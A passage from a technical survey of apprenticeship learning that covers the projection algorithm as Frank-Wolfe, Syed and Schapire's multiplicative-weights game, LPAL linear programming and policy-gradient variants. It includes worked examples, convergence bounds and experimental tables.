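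The theorem also assumes an exact solution of the MDP in every round. Ambainis and Lim allow a solver whose policy is only within ε_RL of optimal, and their stated bound replaces ε² with ε² − ε_RL in the main factor. Their one-round lemma applies only while the squared distance is at least 2ε_RL, so with a solver error of 0.005 it guarantees no progress below a distance of 0.1. The best response's advantage over the current mixture shrinks with the square of the distance, so near the expert the solver's error can exceed that advantage.

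The published proof also assumes that some mixed policy attains the estimated μ_E exactly. An estimate from a few recordings may lie outside the achievable set, and then the distance to it cannot fall to zero. Abbeel and Ng's longer version of the proof shows convergence to a small ball around the estimate.

### The projection algorithm as a Frank-Wolfe method

The Frank-Wolfe method, published in 1956, minimises a smooth convex function h over a convex set. At the current point x, it computes the gradient ∇h(x), finds the point y in the set that minimises ∇h(x) · y, and moves part of the way from x to y. Because the set is convex, the new point is also in it.

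Now let the set consist of the feature expectations of all mixed policies, and let h(x) = ½‖x − μ_E‖². The gradient is x − μ_E, which is the weight vector of the projection algorithm. Minimising its inner product with y means solving the MDP with those weights as costs. The best step towards y has length α, as given by the update formula. Zahavy and colleagues conclude that the two methods are the same at every step, except that Frank-Wolfe restricts α to values between 0 and 1 and the 2004 formula doesn't. If the expert's vector is achievable, α stays in that range automatically, but with an estimated vector the learner has to enforce the limit, or some policies could end up with negative probabilities.

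They also point out that the "projection algorithm" is projection-free in optimisation terms. It projects onto lines, but never has to project a point onto the whole achievable set, which would be infeasible with A^S candidate corners.

In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy and colleagues identify the max-margin algorithm with the "fully corrective" variant of Frank-Wolfe, which recomputes the best mixture of all listed policies in every round. This variant has a better guaranteed convergence rate, and they write that the 2004 experiments had already shown the advantage. But Abbeel and Ng reported that the two algorithms converged at similar speeds, with the projection version slightly ahead.

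### When log(1/ε) rounds are enough

In the three-policy example, the distance fell by a roughly constant factor per round, much faster than 1/√n, because the expert is in the interior of the triangle. For an objective like this one, Frank-Wolfe is known to converge linearly when the solution is an interior point. This means that the error shrinks geometrically, so the number of rounds grows only with log(1/ε).

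However, if an expert is optimal for some cost function that distinguishes between policies, the expert's feature expectations are on the boundary. Suppose the expert in the example has feature expectations (3, 2) instead. This point is on the edge between A and B, and the expert minimises the sum of the two features.

| Distance to expert after round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
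| Expert at (4, 3), interior | 2.24 | 0.49 | 0.032 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| Expert at (3, 2), on an edge | 3.61 | 1.21 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.37 |

An exact match with the second expert gives C no weight. But the algorithm started from C and can only dilute it by adding more of A and B. It alternates between the two, and after four rounds C still has a weight of about 10 percent. Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi (2015), in *On the Global Linear Convergence of Frank-Wolfe Optimization Variants*, call this zig-zagging. They cite lower bounds by Canon and Cullum and by Wolfe, which show that, roughly, the squared distance can't shrink much faster than 1/n when the solution is on a face of the set. According to *Fast convergence of Frank-Wolfe algorithms on polytopes* (2024), Wolfe's bound was the main reason for studying variants of the method.

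Wolfe proposed his own remedy, the away step, in 1970. In each round the learner can move towards the new best response or away from the worst policy already in the mixture, and it chooses the move that reduces the objective more steeply. After round 2 in the edge example, w is proportional to (13, 18). Under these weights the mixture costs 85, B costs 70 and C costs 155. The mixture costs 15 more than B but 70 less than C, so the learner moves away from C. This step cuts C's share of the mixture from 12.6 percent to 0.1 percent and the distance from 0.45 to 0.02.

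A proof of the linear rate took much longer. The survey *Conditional Gradient Methods* (2022) credits Garber and Hazan with the first formal proof for a modified Frank-Wolfe method, in 2013, and Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi with the proof for away steps. Zahavy and colleagues carried the result over to apprenticeship learning. It holds under these conditions:

- The achievable set is a polytope, a shape with finitely many corners and flat faces, as it is in any finite MDP.
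- The objective is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that its curvature has an upper limit and a positive lower limit. Half the squared distance qualifies, but the distance itself doesn't.
- The learner finds an exact best response and knows its feature expectations exactly.
- The learner stores the policies in its mixture with their weights, so that it can take weight away from them.

The expert need not be in the interior. The objective then falls at least as fast as exp(−ρn), with

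ρ = (1 − γ)² F² / (8k).

F is the facial distance of the polytope, the smallest distance between a face and the part of the polytope spanned by the corners not on that face. In the triangle it is the shortest altitude, about 3.5. In a realistic MDP, the polytope has an enormous number of corners and F may be tiny. Zahavy and colleagues leave open how to bound F in terms of the MDP. With D = √k/(1 − γ) and a starting distance of d₀, their bound is (16D²/F²) log(d₀/ε) rounds, compared with D²/ε² for the plain method. Once the logarithm exceeds 1, the new bound is better only if ε is below about a quarter of F. It therefore helps when the match must be very precise, but the older bound may well be smaller for a rough match.

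Their experiments do favour away steps, which had a clear advantage over the other method on both a 5 by 5 gridworld (100 rounds) and a driving simulator (50 rounds), averaged over 10 runs. Neither setting met the third condition, because the learner used Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for its best responses and estimated feature expectations from simulated trajectories. The advantage grew as they used more computation for the best responses and the estimates.

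### The gridworld experiment of 2004

Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithms on a 128 by 128 grid, which is small by current standards. The agent could try to move in four directions, but 30 percent of its attempts resulted in a random move. They divided the grid into 64 regions of 16 by 16 cells and gave each region one feature, which indicated whether the agent was inside. Each region had a 10 percent chance of carrying a reward, so about six did on average. They chose the sizes of the rewards at random and rescaled them to sum to 1. The expert followed the optimal policy.

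The first test, with μ_E known exactly, produced the comparison of convergence speeds mentioned above, averaged over 40 runs. The second varied the number of expert trajectories from 1 to 100,000 and compared the method with three simpler ones, over 20 random grids:

- "Mimic the expert" repeats the expert's action in any cell the expert visited and acts randomly elsewhere.
- A stochastic policy uses the same action probabilities throughout a region, copied from the expert's frequencies there.
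- A majority-vote policy always takes the expert's most frequent action in the region.

Apprenticeship learning came close to the expert's performance with only a few trajectories, far fewer than the other methods needed. It needed even fewer when it was given the regions that carried rewards, but not the sizes of those rewards. The two regional policies did better than mimicry when data were scarce but never reached the expert's level, because a good route often needs different actions within one region.

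The comparison favours apprenticeship learning in two ways. Its solver was given the transition probabilities, which none of the three other methods used. Abbeel and Ng also scored it by the policy on its list with the highest true reward, which a learner without access to that reward could not have identified by itself. The test still shows the benefit of a good set of features, since estimating 64 numbers takes far less data than estimating the right action in each of 16,384 cells.

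### Five driving styles

The driving experiment had no true cost function and tested whether the learner would reproduce five demonstrated styles. The distance features recorded the position of the nearest car in the lane, from 7 car lengths on one side to 2 on the other. Abbeel and Ng ran 30 rounds per style, solving a discretised version of the driving problem in each round, and then chose one of the resulting policies for each style by inspection.

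The table gives the collision entries of the feature expectations and, for each style, the lane entry with the largest discrepancy.

| Style | Collisions, demonstrated | Collisions, learned | Largest lane discrepancy (demonstrated → learned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.000 | 0.000 | Left lane, 0.13 → 0.09 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.117 | 0.133 | Middle lane, 0.47 → 0.32 |
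| Right lane nice: leave the road to avoid cars | 0.000 | 0.000 | Right lane, 0.71 → 0.74 |
| Right lane nasty: return to the road to hit cars | 0.060 | 0.057 | Off-road right, 0.71 → 0.73 |
| Middle lane: ignore other cars | 0.060 | 0.054 | None |

Abbeel and Ng judged that the learner had qualitatively captured every style, and for four of the five the numbers are close to the teacher's. The exception is the nasty driver, where the learned policy hits about 14 percent more cars than the teacher did and spends much less time in the middle lane. This is consistent with the theory, because the matching guarantee applies to the best mixture of the 31 policies on the list, and a person had picked a single one. The learned policy is the worst match of the five by Euclidean distance, but it is better than the demonstration at the stated aim of hitting as many cars as possible.

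## The game-theoretic version: Syed and Schapire's algorithm

Abbeel and Ng's theorem keeps the learner's cost within ε of the expert's, whether above or below. Syed and Schapire objected that the learner then does almost as well as the expert but "also almost as badly". In the three-policy example, the learner has to play C in 40 percent of episodes to match the expert.

Apprenticeship learning needs only one of those two directions. Syed and Schapire dropped the other, and their learner maximizes its advantage over the expert under the cost function that makes that advantage smallest.

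### The game and its value

In their game, one player picks a mixed policy ψ and the other picks a weight vector w from the simplex class. The policy player tries to minimize the payoff w · g(ψ), which is the learner's excess cost over the expert, and the weight player tries to maximize it.

The game can be written as a matrix with one row per feature and one column per deterministic policy, where each entry is the gap between that policy and the expert in that feature. Syed and Schapire changed the set of weights to put the game in this form, so von Neumann's minimax theorem applies directly.

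Let v* be the improvement over the expert that the best mixed policy guarantees. In cost form,

−v* = min over ψ of max over w of w · g(ψ)

= max over w of min over ψ of w · g(ψ) ≤ 0.

The second line follows from the minimax theorem. As in the driving game, a learner that knows w can do at least as well as the expert, so v* is never negative. This holds even if the expert randomises and its policy is not one of the columns, because every MDP has a deterministic optimal policy.

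It is positive exactly when some mixed policy has a lower total than the expert on every feature, because the opponent can put all its weight on any feature where the learner fails to improve on the expert.

For the three policies A = (1, 4), B = (4, 1) and C = (5, 5) and the expert at (4, 3), the gaps are:

| Policy | Near misses | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 1 |
| B | 0 | −2 |
| C | 1 | 2 |

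C is worse than the expert on both features, and the learner has no reason to use it. If it plays A with probability a and B otherwise, its gaps are −3a and 3a − 2. Raising a improves the first and worsens the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they meet, at a = 1/3. Both gaps are then −1, and v* = 1. The mixture's feature expectations are

1/3 · (1, 4) + 2/3 · (4, 1) = (3, 2),

which is one near miss and one minute below the expert. Its cost is therefore lower by exactly 1 under every weighting in the simplex. No mixture can guarantee more, because under the weights (1/2, 1/2) A and B each save 1 and C costs 1.5 extra.

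Neither policy is enough on its own. A loses one minute more than the expert, so its worst-case gap is 1. B has as many near misses as the expert, so its worst-case gap is 0.

### Multiplicative weights, line by line

For a realistic MDP, the table has k rows but A^S columns, which is too many to write down. Freund and Schapire had shown how to solve such games approximately by repeated play. One player keeps a weight on each of its strategies and adjusts the weights after every round, and the other player responds. Syed and Schapire assigned the weights to the k features, so the program never has to list the policies. In the resulting algorithm, MWAL, the program plays both sides, and the method doesn't assume a hostile environment.

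In cost form it runs as follows.

1. Choose a number of rounds T, and set β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)), which is slightly below 1.
2. Give every feature the weight W(i) = 1.
3. At the start of each round, divide the weights by their sum to get w.
4. Solve the MDP with cost w · φ(s, a) to get a policy πₜ.
5. Compute or estimate μ(πₜ), and subtract the estimate of μ_E to get the gaps g(i).
6. Multiply each W(i) by β^x(i), where x(i) = (2 − (1 − γ) g(i))/4, and return to step 3.
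7. After T rounds, return the mixed policy that picks each of π₁, …, π_T with probability 1/T.

The expert doesn't directly influence step 4, because subtracting μ_E changes every policy's score by the same amount. The demonstrations affect the algorithm only through the gaps in step 5, which influence the weights in later rounds.

The features lie between −1 and 1, so (1 − γ) g(i) lies between −2 and 2, and the formula in step 6 maps it to the range from 0 to 1 that Freund and Schapire's analysis requires. Every weight shrinks, but the weight on the feature where the learner does worst relative to the expert shrinks least. After step 3 rescales the weights, that feature has a larger share of the total, so it counts for more in choosing the next policy. After many rounds, a feature's weight is exponential in its accumulated gap.

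On the three-policy example the sequence of best responses does not even depend on β. A is the best response when near misses carry more weight, and B when lost time does. Breaking ties in favour of B gives:

| Round | Heavier feature | Best response | Rounds of A and B so far | Gaps of the mixture | Worst-case gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equal | B | 0 and 1 | (0, −2) | 0 |
| 2 | Near misses | A | 1 and 1 | (−1.5, −0.5) | −0.5 |
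| 3 | Lost time | B | 1 and 2 | (−1, −1) | −1 |
| 4 | Equal | B | 1 and 3 | (−0.75, −1.25) | −0.75 |
| 5 | Near misses | A | 2 and 3 | (−1.2, −0.8) | −0.8 |
| 6 | Lost time | B | 2 and 4 | (−1, −1) | −1 |

The weights return to equality after every third round, and the mixture is then the exact solution. C never appears.

Only the average solves the game, while the individual policies keep alternating between A and B however long the algorithm runs. Syed's (2010) doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards*, shows that for large enough T the last policy achieves v* by itself if all k gaps of the lexicographically optimal policy differ. The lexicographically optimal policy is the one that makes the largest gap as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on. The example does not meet this condition because both gaps equal −1.

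### Why the average works, and how many rounds it takes

The proof combines a fact about each player. In every round the policy player moves second, with w in front of it, so the excess cost w · g of its best response is at most −v*. The weight player, for its part, does almost as well on average as if it had put all its weight on the best single feature from the start. Freund and Schapire bound the shortfall by

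√(2 ln k / T) + ln k / T

per round, for payoffs between 0 and 1. The best single feature is the one with the largest average gap, and the average gap is the gap of the final mixture. Hence the mixture's worst-case gap is at most −v* plus an error that vanishes as T grows.

The logarithm arises because each feature starts with a 1/k share of the weight, and raising that share to nearly 1 by repeated multiplication takes a number of doublings proportional to ln k.

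Syed and Schapire's Theorem 2 states the result with all approximations included. Given enough demonstrations, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(ψ, c) ≤ J(π_E, c) − v* + ε

for the true cost c, if

T ≥ 9 ln k / (2 (ε′(1 − γ))²) and 3ε′ + 2ε_F + ε_P + 2ε_H + 2ε_R/(1 − γ) ≤ ε.

ε_F is the error in the feature expectations of step 5, ε_P is the planning error of step 4, ε_H is the effect of cutting off the recorded trajectories, and ε_R is the largest part of the true cost that the features can't express. In terms of rewards, the first inequality is V(ψ) ≥ V(π_E) + v* − ε.

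Planning error is an additive term in this bound. A solver that misses the optimum by 0.005 adds at most 0.005 to the learner's excess cost, whereas the same error in the projection algorithm can stop progress near the expert.

The number of rounds MWAL needs grows with ln k, compared with k ln k in Abbeel and Ng's theorem. With k = 10,000 features, ln k is about 9 and k ln k is about 92,000. Both methods solve one planning problem and perform one evaluation per round, but MWAL doesn't need a quadratic program at the end.

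For small k, the constants matter more. On Abbeel and Ng's gridworld, with ε = 1 and no other errors, the printed condition requires about 1.7 million rounds, compared with 640,000 under the sharper bound for the projection algorithm. Syed's proof also omits a factor of 4 when undoing the rescaling of step 6. Restoring it multiplies the required rounds by 16 but doesn't change the dependence on k. The argument that MWAL is faster therefore applies mainly to problems with many features.

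Steps 4 and 5 need the transition probabilities or a simulator. Syed and Schapire sketch a variant that estimates the transitions from the expert's trajectories. It uses the estimate only for state-action pairs that the expert visited often and sends every other pair to a "dead state", so the learner has no incentive to choose those pairs.

### The improvement depends on known signs

Suppose the expert in the example is a taxi driver who is paid by the minute and ignores near misses. The true weights are then (0, −1). The expert's cost is −3 and the cost of the policy at (3, 2) is −2, so the learner is worse by 1, the same amount by which it was expected to be better. The theorem's guarantee does not cover these weights because they lie outside the simplex. A learner that matched the expert at (4, 3) would have had the same cost as the expert.

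The designer therefore has to get every sign right. This is easy for collisions but harder for following distance, where neither sign is right because both extremes are undesirable. A designer can split such a quantity into two features, "too close" and "too far", each with a clear sign.

Syed and Schapire nevertheless wrote that their different assumptions about weights and features are "of no real consequence". They argued that adding the negative of every feature and a zero feature recovers all the costs that Abbeel and Ng allow. Three years later, Syed wrote in his thesis that the same differences were "seemingly superficial" but had important consequences for the learned policy.

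The three-policy example supports the later view. With the added features, the gaps are (−3, 1, 3, −1, 0) for A, (0, −2, 0, 2, 0) for B and (1, 2, −1, −2, 0) for C. Any mixture that differs from the expert on either original feature now has a positive gap on at least one feature, so the best worst-case gap is zero and only an exact match achieves it. Although the demonstrations and the set of policies are unchanged, C's weight returns to 40 percent and the improvement of 1 disappears. The two assumptions can express the same cost functions, as the original paper says, but only if the learner gives up the knowledge of signs that let it outperform the expert.

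Syed proves this for each feature separately. If the list contains both a feature and its negative, an optimal policy must match the expert exactly on that feature. The thesis also considers the case of a single feature whose sign is known. The cost is then that feature up to scale, so the learner has to plan but doesn't need an expert.

Units matter as well as signs. If we measure lost time in hours, the second column of the gap table shrinks by a factor of 60, and the optimal share of A falls from 33 percent to about 1 percent. The learner ends up near (3.97, 1.03), saving almost 2 minutes and hardly any near misses. The larger unit makes the learner favor saving time, even though it shrinks the numbers, because the game scores the learner by its smallest improvement and a saving measured in hours is a small number. Rescaling a feature by a positive factor can change how the learner divides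 the improvement, but not whether v* is positive.

Prior knowledge can also take the form of a rough guess at the whole cost function. Junca and Leiva let the designer supply such a guess, ĉ, and look for a cost c that minimises

α ‖c − ĉ‖² + J(π_E, c) − min over π of J(π, c).

The last two terms measure how far the expert is from optimal under c. The larger α is, the more weight the guess gets relative to the demonstrations. The learner then adopts an optimal policy for the cost it finds, so it does at least as well as the expert under that cost. This guarantee is weaker than Syed and Schapire's, since the learned cost may not be the true one.

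### Playing without an expert

A learner that knows the signs can do something sensible with no demonstrations at all. Setting μ_E = 0 in MWAL gives a policy that minimises its own worst-case cost,

min over ψ of max over w of w · μ(ψ),

to within ε, after the same number of rounds. In the three-policy example this is an even mixture of A and B, with feature expectations (2.5, 2.5) and a worst-case cost of 2.5. The expert's presence moved the solution to (3, 2), whose worst-case cost is 3. Demonstrations therefore still influence a learner that beats the expert, because they set the point from which it measures improvement on each feature.

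The difference can decide which policy the learner chooses. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, give an example with two routes and two possible reward functions. If each reward is subtracted from 100 to give a cost, the expert's top route costs 0 under the first function and 30 under the second, and the bottom route costs 10 under both. In the expert-relative game, the learner chooses the top route, because the bottom route would cost 10 more than the expert's under the first function. A learner that minimises its worst-case cost chooses the bottom route, because its worst-case cost is 10, compared with 30 for the top route.

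Huang and colleagues prefer the second answer, but still use the demonstrations to shrink the cost class, keeping only the weights under which the expert is within some ε of optimal. With ε = 25, both cost functions in the example remain, because the expert's shortfall is at most 20. If we assumed the expert was exactly optimal, the second function could have a weight of at most 1/3. The top route would then also have a cost of at most 10, so there would be no reason to leave it.

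Multiplicative weights do not suit this version because the algorithm would need a weight for each corner of the surviving class, a polytope that may have exponentially many corners. Huang and colleagues instead use the ellipsoid method, which solves the problem exactly in polynomial time, and a faster online-learning method whose error shrinks as 1/√T.

The cost class also affects what a learner does when it has no expert. Under the l2 class, the worst-case cost is the length of the vector μ(ψ). *Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward* (2021) points out that when the feature expectations form a probability distribution, as they do in a finite MDP with one indicator per state, the shortest vector is the uniform distribution. In such an MDP, the policy with the lowest worst-case cost visits every state equally often, if the environment permits it. The paper then builds a set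 of policies for an agent that will see the reward at test time and can choose among them.

### The car-driving experiments

Syed and Schapire compared MWAL with the projection algorithm in a three-lane highway simulator. They used three features, each with a known sign. Negating the features and adding 1 to each changes no comparison and gives basis costs of 1 for contact with another car and 1/2 otherwise; 1 for driving on the grass and 1/2 otherwise; and 1/2, 1/4 or 0 for slow, medium or fast driving.

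One expert drove at top speed and was indifferent to collisions. The other drove as slowly as possible and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection, from the fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL, from the fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
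| Projection, from the bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL, from the bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection algorithm reproduced both drivers faithfully, including the one nobody would want to reproduce. MWAL did better than both.

The theorem explains the result with the bad expert. Driving at medium speed without collisions does better than the expert on all three features, so v* is positive and the learner can ignore most of the expert's demonstrations.

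The fast expert already drives at top speed, so no policy can make the speed gap negative, and v* = 0. A copy of the expert would therefore satisfy the theorem as well as the learned policy does, even though the learned policy has less than half as many collisions. The reduction in collisions comes from the algorithm. MWAL's weights shrink but never reach zero, so in every round the planner can lower the cost by choosing a policy with the same speed and fewer collisions. Syed explains that the learner doesn't slow down to avoid the remaining collisions because the opponent could then put all its weight on speed.

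The run without an expert depends on the same effect. Syed and Schapire describe its policy as the best one for the worst-case cost function. With these features, though, driving slowly is equally good in the worst case if it also avoids every collision and stays on the road, because the largest of its three basis costs is 1/2 per step, the same as for careful driving at medium speed. The worst-case objective rules out speeds at which collisions become unavoidable, and the positive weight on speed then favors medium speed over slow.

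Syed's thesis adds an experiment with three experts, each optimal for one feature and mediocre on the other two. For all three, v* is zero for the same reason as with the fast expert. When the true cost depended only on the expert's best feature, MWAL matched the expert. Averaged over 10,000 randomly drawn weight vectors, its cost was lower than the expert's by 1.58, 2.44 and 2.25. Syed suspects that the lexicographic tendency of multiplicative weights helps explain this, since a linear program for the same game did worse.

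All of these experiments used a toy simulator with three features whose signs were correct by construction. They are good evidence that MWAL exploits correct signs, but they don't test how often a designer gets the signs right in a harder task.

### Better than the average demonstration

MWAL compares the learner's average with the expert's average. Suppose the expert's mean of (4, 3) comes from two recordings, a good one at (2, 3) and a poor one at (6, 3). The learner's average of (3, 2) beats that mean under every weighting, but someone who cares only about near misses would prefer the first recording. The learner's episodes also vary, and in a third of them it plays A and loses 4 minutes, more than in either recording.

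Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, make this criticism of both feature matching and Syed and Schapire's game. They ask for behaviour that is better than each demonstration on every cost feature, which guarantees a cost no higher than the demonstration's under any non-negative weights, even if the weights differ from one demonstration to the next. Since that is often impossible, they minimise a penalty called subdominance. For feature totals f of the learner's trajectory and f̃ of a demonstration, one version is

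Σᵢ max(0, αᵢ(fᵢ − f̃ᵢ) + 1),

where αᵢ sets how large a margin feature i needs. A poor demonstration is easy to beat by the margin and then contributes nothing, whereas in an average it would drag the standard down. On a task of moving a computer cursor to a target, their method beat 78 percent of human demonstrations on every feature at once. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a widely used alternative, managed 50 percent, or 72 percent after the researchers removed selected bad recordings.

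Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, use the same penalty to train neural-network policies directly. Their best result with human data was on a simulated lunar lander, where the policy trained by repeated simulation earned an average return of 193, compared with 173 for the human demonstrations. All five baselines had negative returns. Results with synthetic demonstrations were more mixed. On a hopping robot, for example, the same method earned 1,470, while one baseline earned 2,657. Neither MWAL nor any other solver of Syed and Schapire's game was among the baselines, so these results don't show how much the per-demonstration standard helps beyond knowing the weights' signs. The newer guarantees need that knowledge too, because a trajectory with smaller feature totals is certain to have a lower cost only if no weight is negative.

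## Solving the problem without repeated planning

The projection algorithm and MWAL choose their weights differently, but, as Syed and Schapire point out, both repeat the same two slow steps: finding an optimal policy for a given cost function and computing its feature expectations. A round takes seconds in a small gridworld, but if training one policy takes a day, 30 rounds take a month. Ho and colleagues add that methods of this kind lose even a guarantee of local optimality when the learner solves the planning problems only approximately. That is too harsh on MWAL, whose error bound grows only by the planning error, but the running time is still an obstacle.

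### One linear program

Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) removed the repeated planning loop for the simplex class in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*. Some basis cost is always among the worst costs in the simplex, so their method, LPAL (Linear Programming Apprenticeship Learning), replaces the opponent with k inequalities, one for each basis cost.

The unknowns are a bound b and an occupancy measure ρ, with one number ρ(s, a) ≥ 0 for each state-action pair. In cost form, the program minimises b subject to

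Σ ρ(s, a) φᵢ(s, a) − μ_E(i) ≤ b for each feature i, and

Σₐ ρ(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) ρ(s′, a′) for each state s.

The sum in the first line runs over all state-action pairs, and the sum on the right of the second line runs over all pairs (s′, a′) that may precede s. The probability of starting in s is p₀(s).

The second line contains the Bellman flow constraints. They require the discounted visits to a state to equal the visits that start there plus the discounted visits that arrive from elsewhere. Without them, the program could choose to spend all its time in pleasant states that no policy can reach so often. Any ρ that satisfies them is the occupancy measure of the policy

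π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / Σₐ′ ρ(s, a′),

so the learner reads its policy off the solution by division. In a state with no visits the fraction is undefined, and any action will do. The result is a single policy, whereas MWAL returns a mixture. If the estimate of each expert feature expectation is within ε of the truth, the learner's cost is at most the expert's minus v* plus 2ε.

The three-policy example fits this form if A, B and C are the three actions in a task with one state and one step. The program then minimises b subject to

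ρ(A) + 4ρ(B) + 5ρ(C) − 4 ≤ b,

4ρ(A) + ρ(B) + 5ρ(C) − 3 ≤ b,

ρ(A) + ρ(B) + ρ(C) = 1.

The solution is ρ = (1/3, 2/3, 0) with b = −1, the same mixture that MWAL reached by averaging.

The weights (1/2, 1/2), used earlier to show that no mixture can do better, are the opponent's optimal strategy. In general, such weights come from the dual, a companion linear program with the same optimal value. Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2021), in *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, show that the dual's unknowns are the cost weights and a value function, which gives the expected future cost from each state. Solving the dual gives the weights under which the expert falls least short of optimal. If the expert is optimal for the true cost, the solutions are exactly the costs in the class that make the expert optimal. These costs are the full set of answers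 to the inverse reinforcement learning problem, and LPAL does not have to choose among them.

This reduction to k constraints fails for the l2 class. The worst weights are g/‖g‖₂, so each direction of the feature gap g has its own worst weight vector, and omitting any of them makes the computed gap too small for some policy. With two features, a list of eight evenly spaced directions underestimates the gap by up to 7.6 percent, and the list needed for a fixed accuracy grows exponentially with the number of features. Still, minimising ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ under the same flow constraints is a single convex program, though not a linear one. The l∞ ball has 2ᵏ corners but is easier to handle, because k extra variables can stand for the absolute differences. Kamoutsi and colleagues use that class in *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning* and also get a single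 convex program over occupancy measures.

### What LPAL gains and loses

Syed timed the algorithms on gridworlds like those used in 2004, with one feature per region and an optimal expert. The table gives the average number of seconds each algorithm needed to reach 95 percent of the expert's reward.

| Grid | Features | MWAL | LPAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 × 48 | 64 | 61 | 9 |
| 48 × 48 | 2,304 | 2,321 | 11 |
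| 128 × 128 | 64 | 406 | 80 |
| 256 × 256 | 64 | 1,874 | 589 |

LPAL was roughly 3 to 10 times as fast as MWAL across the seven grid sizes that Syed tried with 64 features, and about 200 times as fast with 2,304 features. Although MWAL's number of rounds should grow only with the logarithm of the number of features, its running time rose almost in proportion to that number, presumably because each round has to evaluate the policy on every feature. Linear programming alone doesn't explain the gain, because a hybrid that kept MWAL's rounds but called the linear-program solver in each one took more than eight hours on the largest grid.

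LPAL did less well when the expert was suboptimal. In Syed's driving test with the three one-feature experts, it lowered the average cost by 0.59, 0.94 and 0.63, less than two-fifths of MWAL's improvement each time. Since v* was zero for all three experts, a copy of the expert would also have solved the linear program, whose objective doesn't favour solutions that do better on the remaining features. A second linear program could break such ties by minimising the sum of the gaps while holding b at its minimum.

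The more serious limit is problem size, because LPAL has one variable for every state-action pair, about 262,000 on the largest grid in the table. It also needs the transition probabilities. A car with continuous position and speed has infinitely many state-action pairs, so LPAL can't be applied to it directly.

### Following the gradient of the worst-case gap

Ho and colleagues kept LPAL's objective but searched over the parameters θ of a policy π_θ, which can be a neural network. If c* is the worst cost for the current policy, and no other cost is equally bad, then

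∇δ(π_θ) = ∇J(π_θ, c*).

The gradient can treat c* as fixed because c* is already at its maximum, so a small change in it has no first-order effect on the gap. Their basic algorithm, IM-REINFORCE, repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy, record trajectories and estimate the feature gap g.
2. Compute the worst weights. For the l2 class they are g/‖g‖₂. For the simplex class, all the weight goes on the feature with the largest gap.
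3. Estimate the gradient as the average of ∇log π_θ(a | s) · Q(s, a) over the recorded visits, where Q(s, a) is the expected future cost, under the worst weights, after taking action a in state s.
4. Take a small step against the gradient.

A learner that moves too far toward the best response can raise its worst-case cost. In the driving game, this happens when a learner that always overtakes switches fully to the best response, hanging back. If each step instead changes the probability of hanging back by 0.02, that probability rises from zero to 0.24 and then alternates between 0.24 and 0.26. The worst-case cost is 2.52 at both points, compared with the game's value of 2.5.

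That example has a single minimum, but with a neural network the gap is not a convex function of θ, and the method guarantees only a local minimum. The gradient estimates are also very noisy. IM-TRPO, the more elaborate version, therefore adapts trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far the action probabilities may move in one step. The worst cost changes even within such a step, but the learner can recompute it without driving again. It reweights the recorded actions by how much more or less likely the new policy is to take them, uses them to estimate the new feature gap, and computes the worst weights with the same formula as before. An iteration took 8 to 9 seconds with or without this recomputation.

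The 2016 experiments used the two cost classes on different tasks, so they don't show which class is better. Ho and colleagues tested IM-REINFORCE with the simplex class on 64 by 64 gridworlds, comparing it with behavioural cloning and LPAL, which finds the global optimum. IM-REINFORCE reached at least 98 percent of LPAL's performance from similar amounts of expert data. On a grid with 65,536 states, it took about 4 minutes, while LPAL took 10 on average. Local minima therefore did little harm in the gridworlds, but these policies were tables and the gradients were exact, which is much easier than training a network from samples.

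The remaining tests used the l2 class. In a task where the agent catches some moving targets and avoids others, IM-TRPO imitated the expert almost perfectly with 27, 52 or 102 observed quantities, while IM-REINFORCE learned far more slowly. In a planar navigation task, IM-TRPO matched the expert's cost, as did CIOC, an inverse reinforcement learning method that, unlike IM-TRPO, needs the derivatives of the dynamics.

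For highway driving, IM-TRPO received 610 sensor readings, whereas CIOC had the positions and velocities of all cars and a full model. Average speeds, in kilometres per hour, were:

| Style | Human | CIOC | IM-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 158.2 | 158.1 | 147.8 |
| Evasive | 149.5 | 150.1 | 110.4 |
| Tailgater | 115.3 | 97.5 | 97.6 |

Ho and colleagues judged that the learned driving resembled the demonstrations qualitatively and quantitatively. This overstates the match for the evasive style, since the learner drove 26 percent slower than the person. It did keep the other features of the style, spending 4.6 seconds behind other cars compared with the person's 4.5. The result was still impressive for its time, given how little the learner could observe.

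### Two players who both take small steps

In IM-REINFORCE the cost player still gives a best response. Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021), in *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, let both players move gradually, and they count the learner's mistakes during training as well as afterwards. This matters for a car that learns on real roads. (Their introduction credits the projection algorithm to Syed, Bowling and Schapire and MWAL to Abbeel and Ng, which is the wrong way round. Their later account has it right.)

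They consider episodes of H steps without discounting, and a cost between 0 and 1 for every state-action pair at every step. In episode k, the learner follows policy πₖ and the cost player holds cost cₖ. Both then take a step of mirror descent, a form of gradient descent that penalises large moves:

πₖ₊₁(a | s) is proportional to πₖ(a | s) · exp(−η Qₖ(s, a)),

cₖ₊₁ = cₖ + η′ (ρₖ − ρ_E), cut off at 0 and 1.

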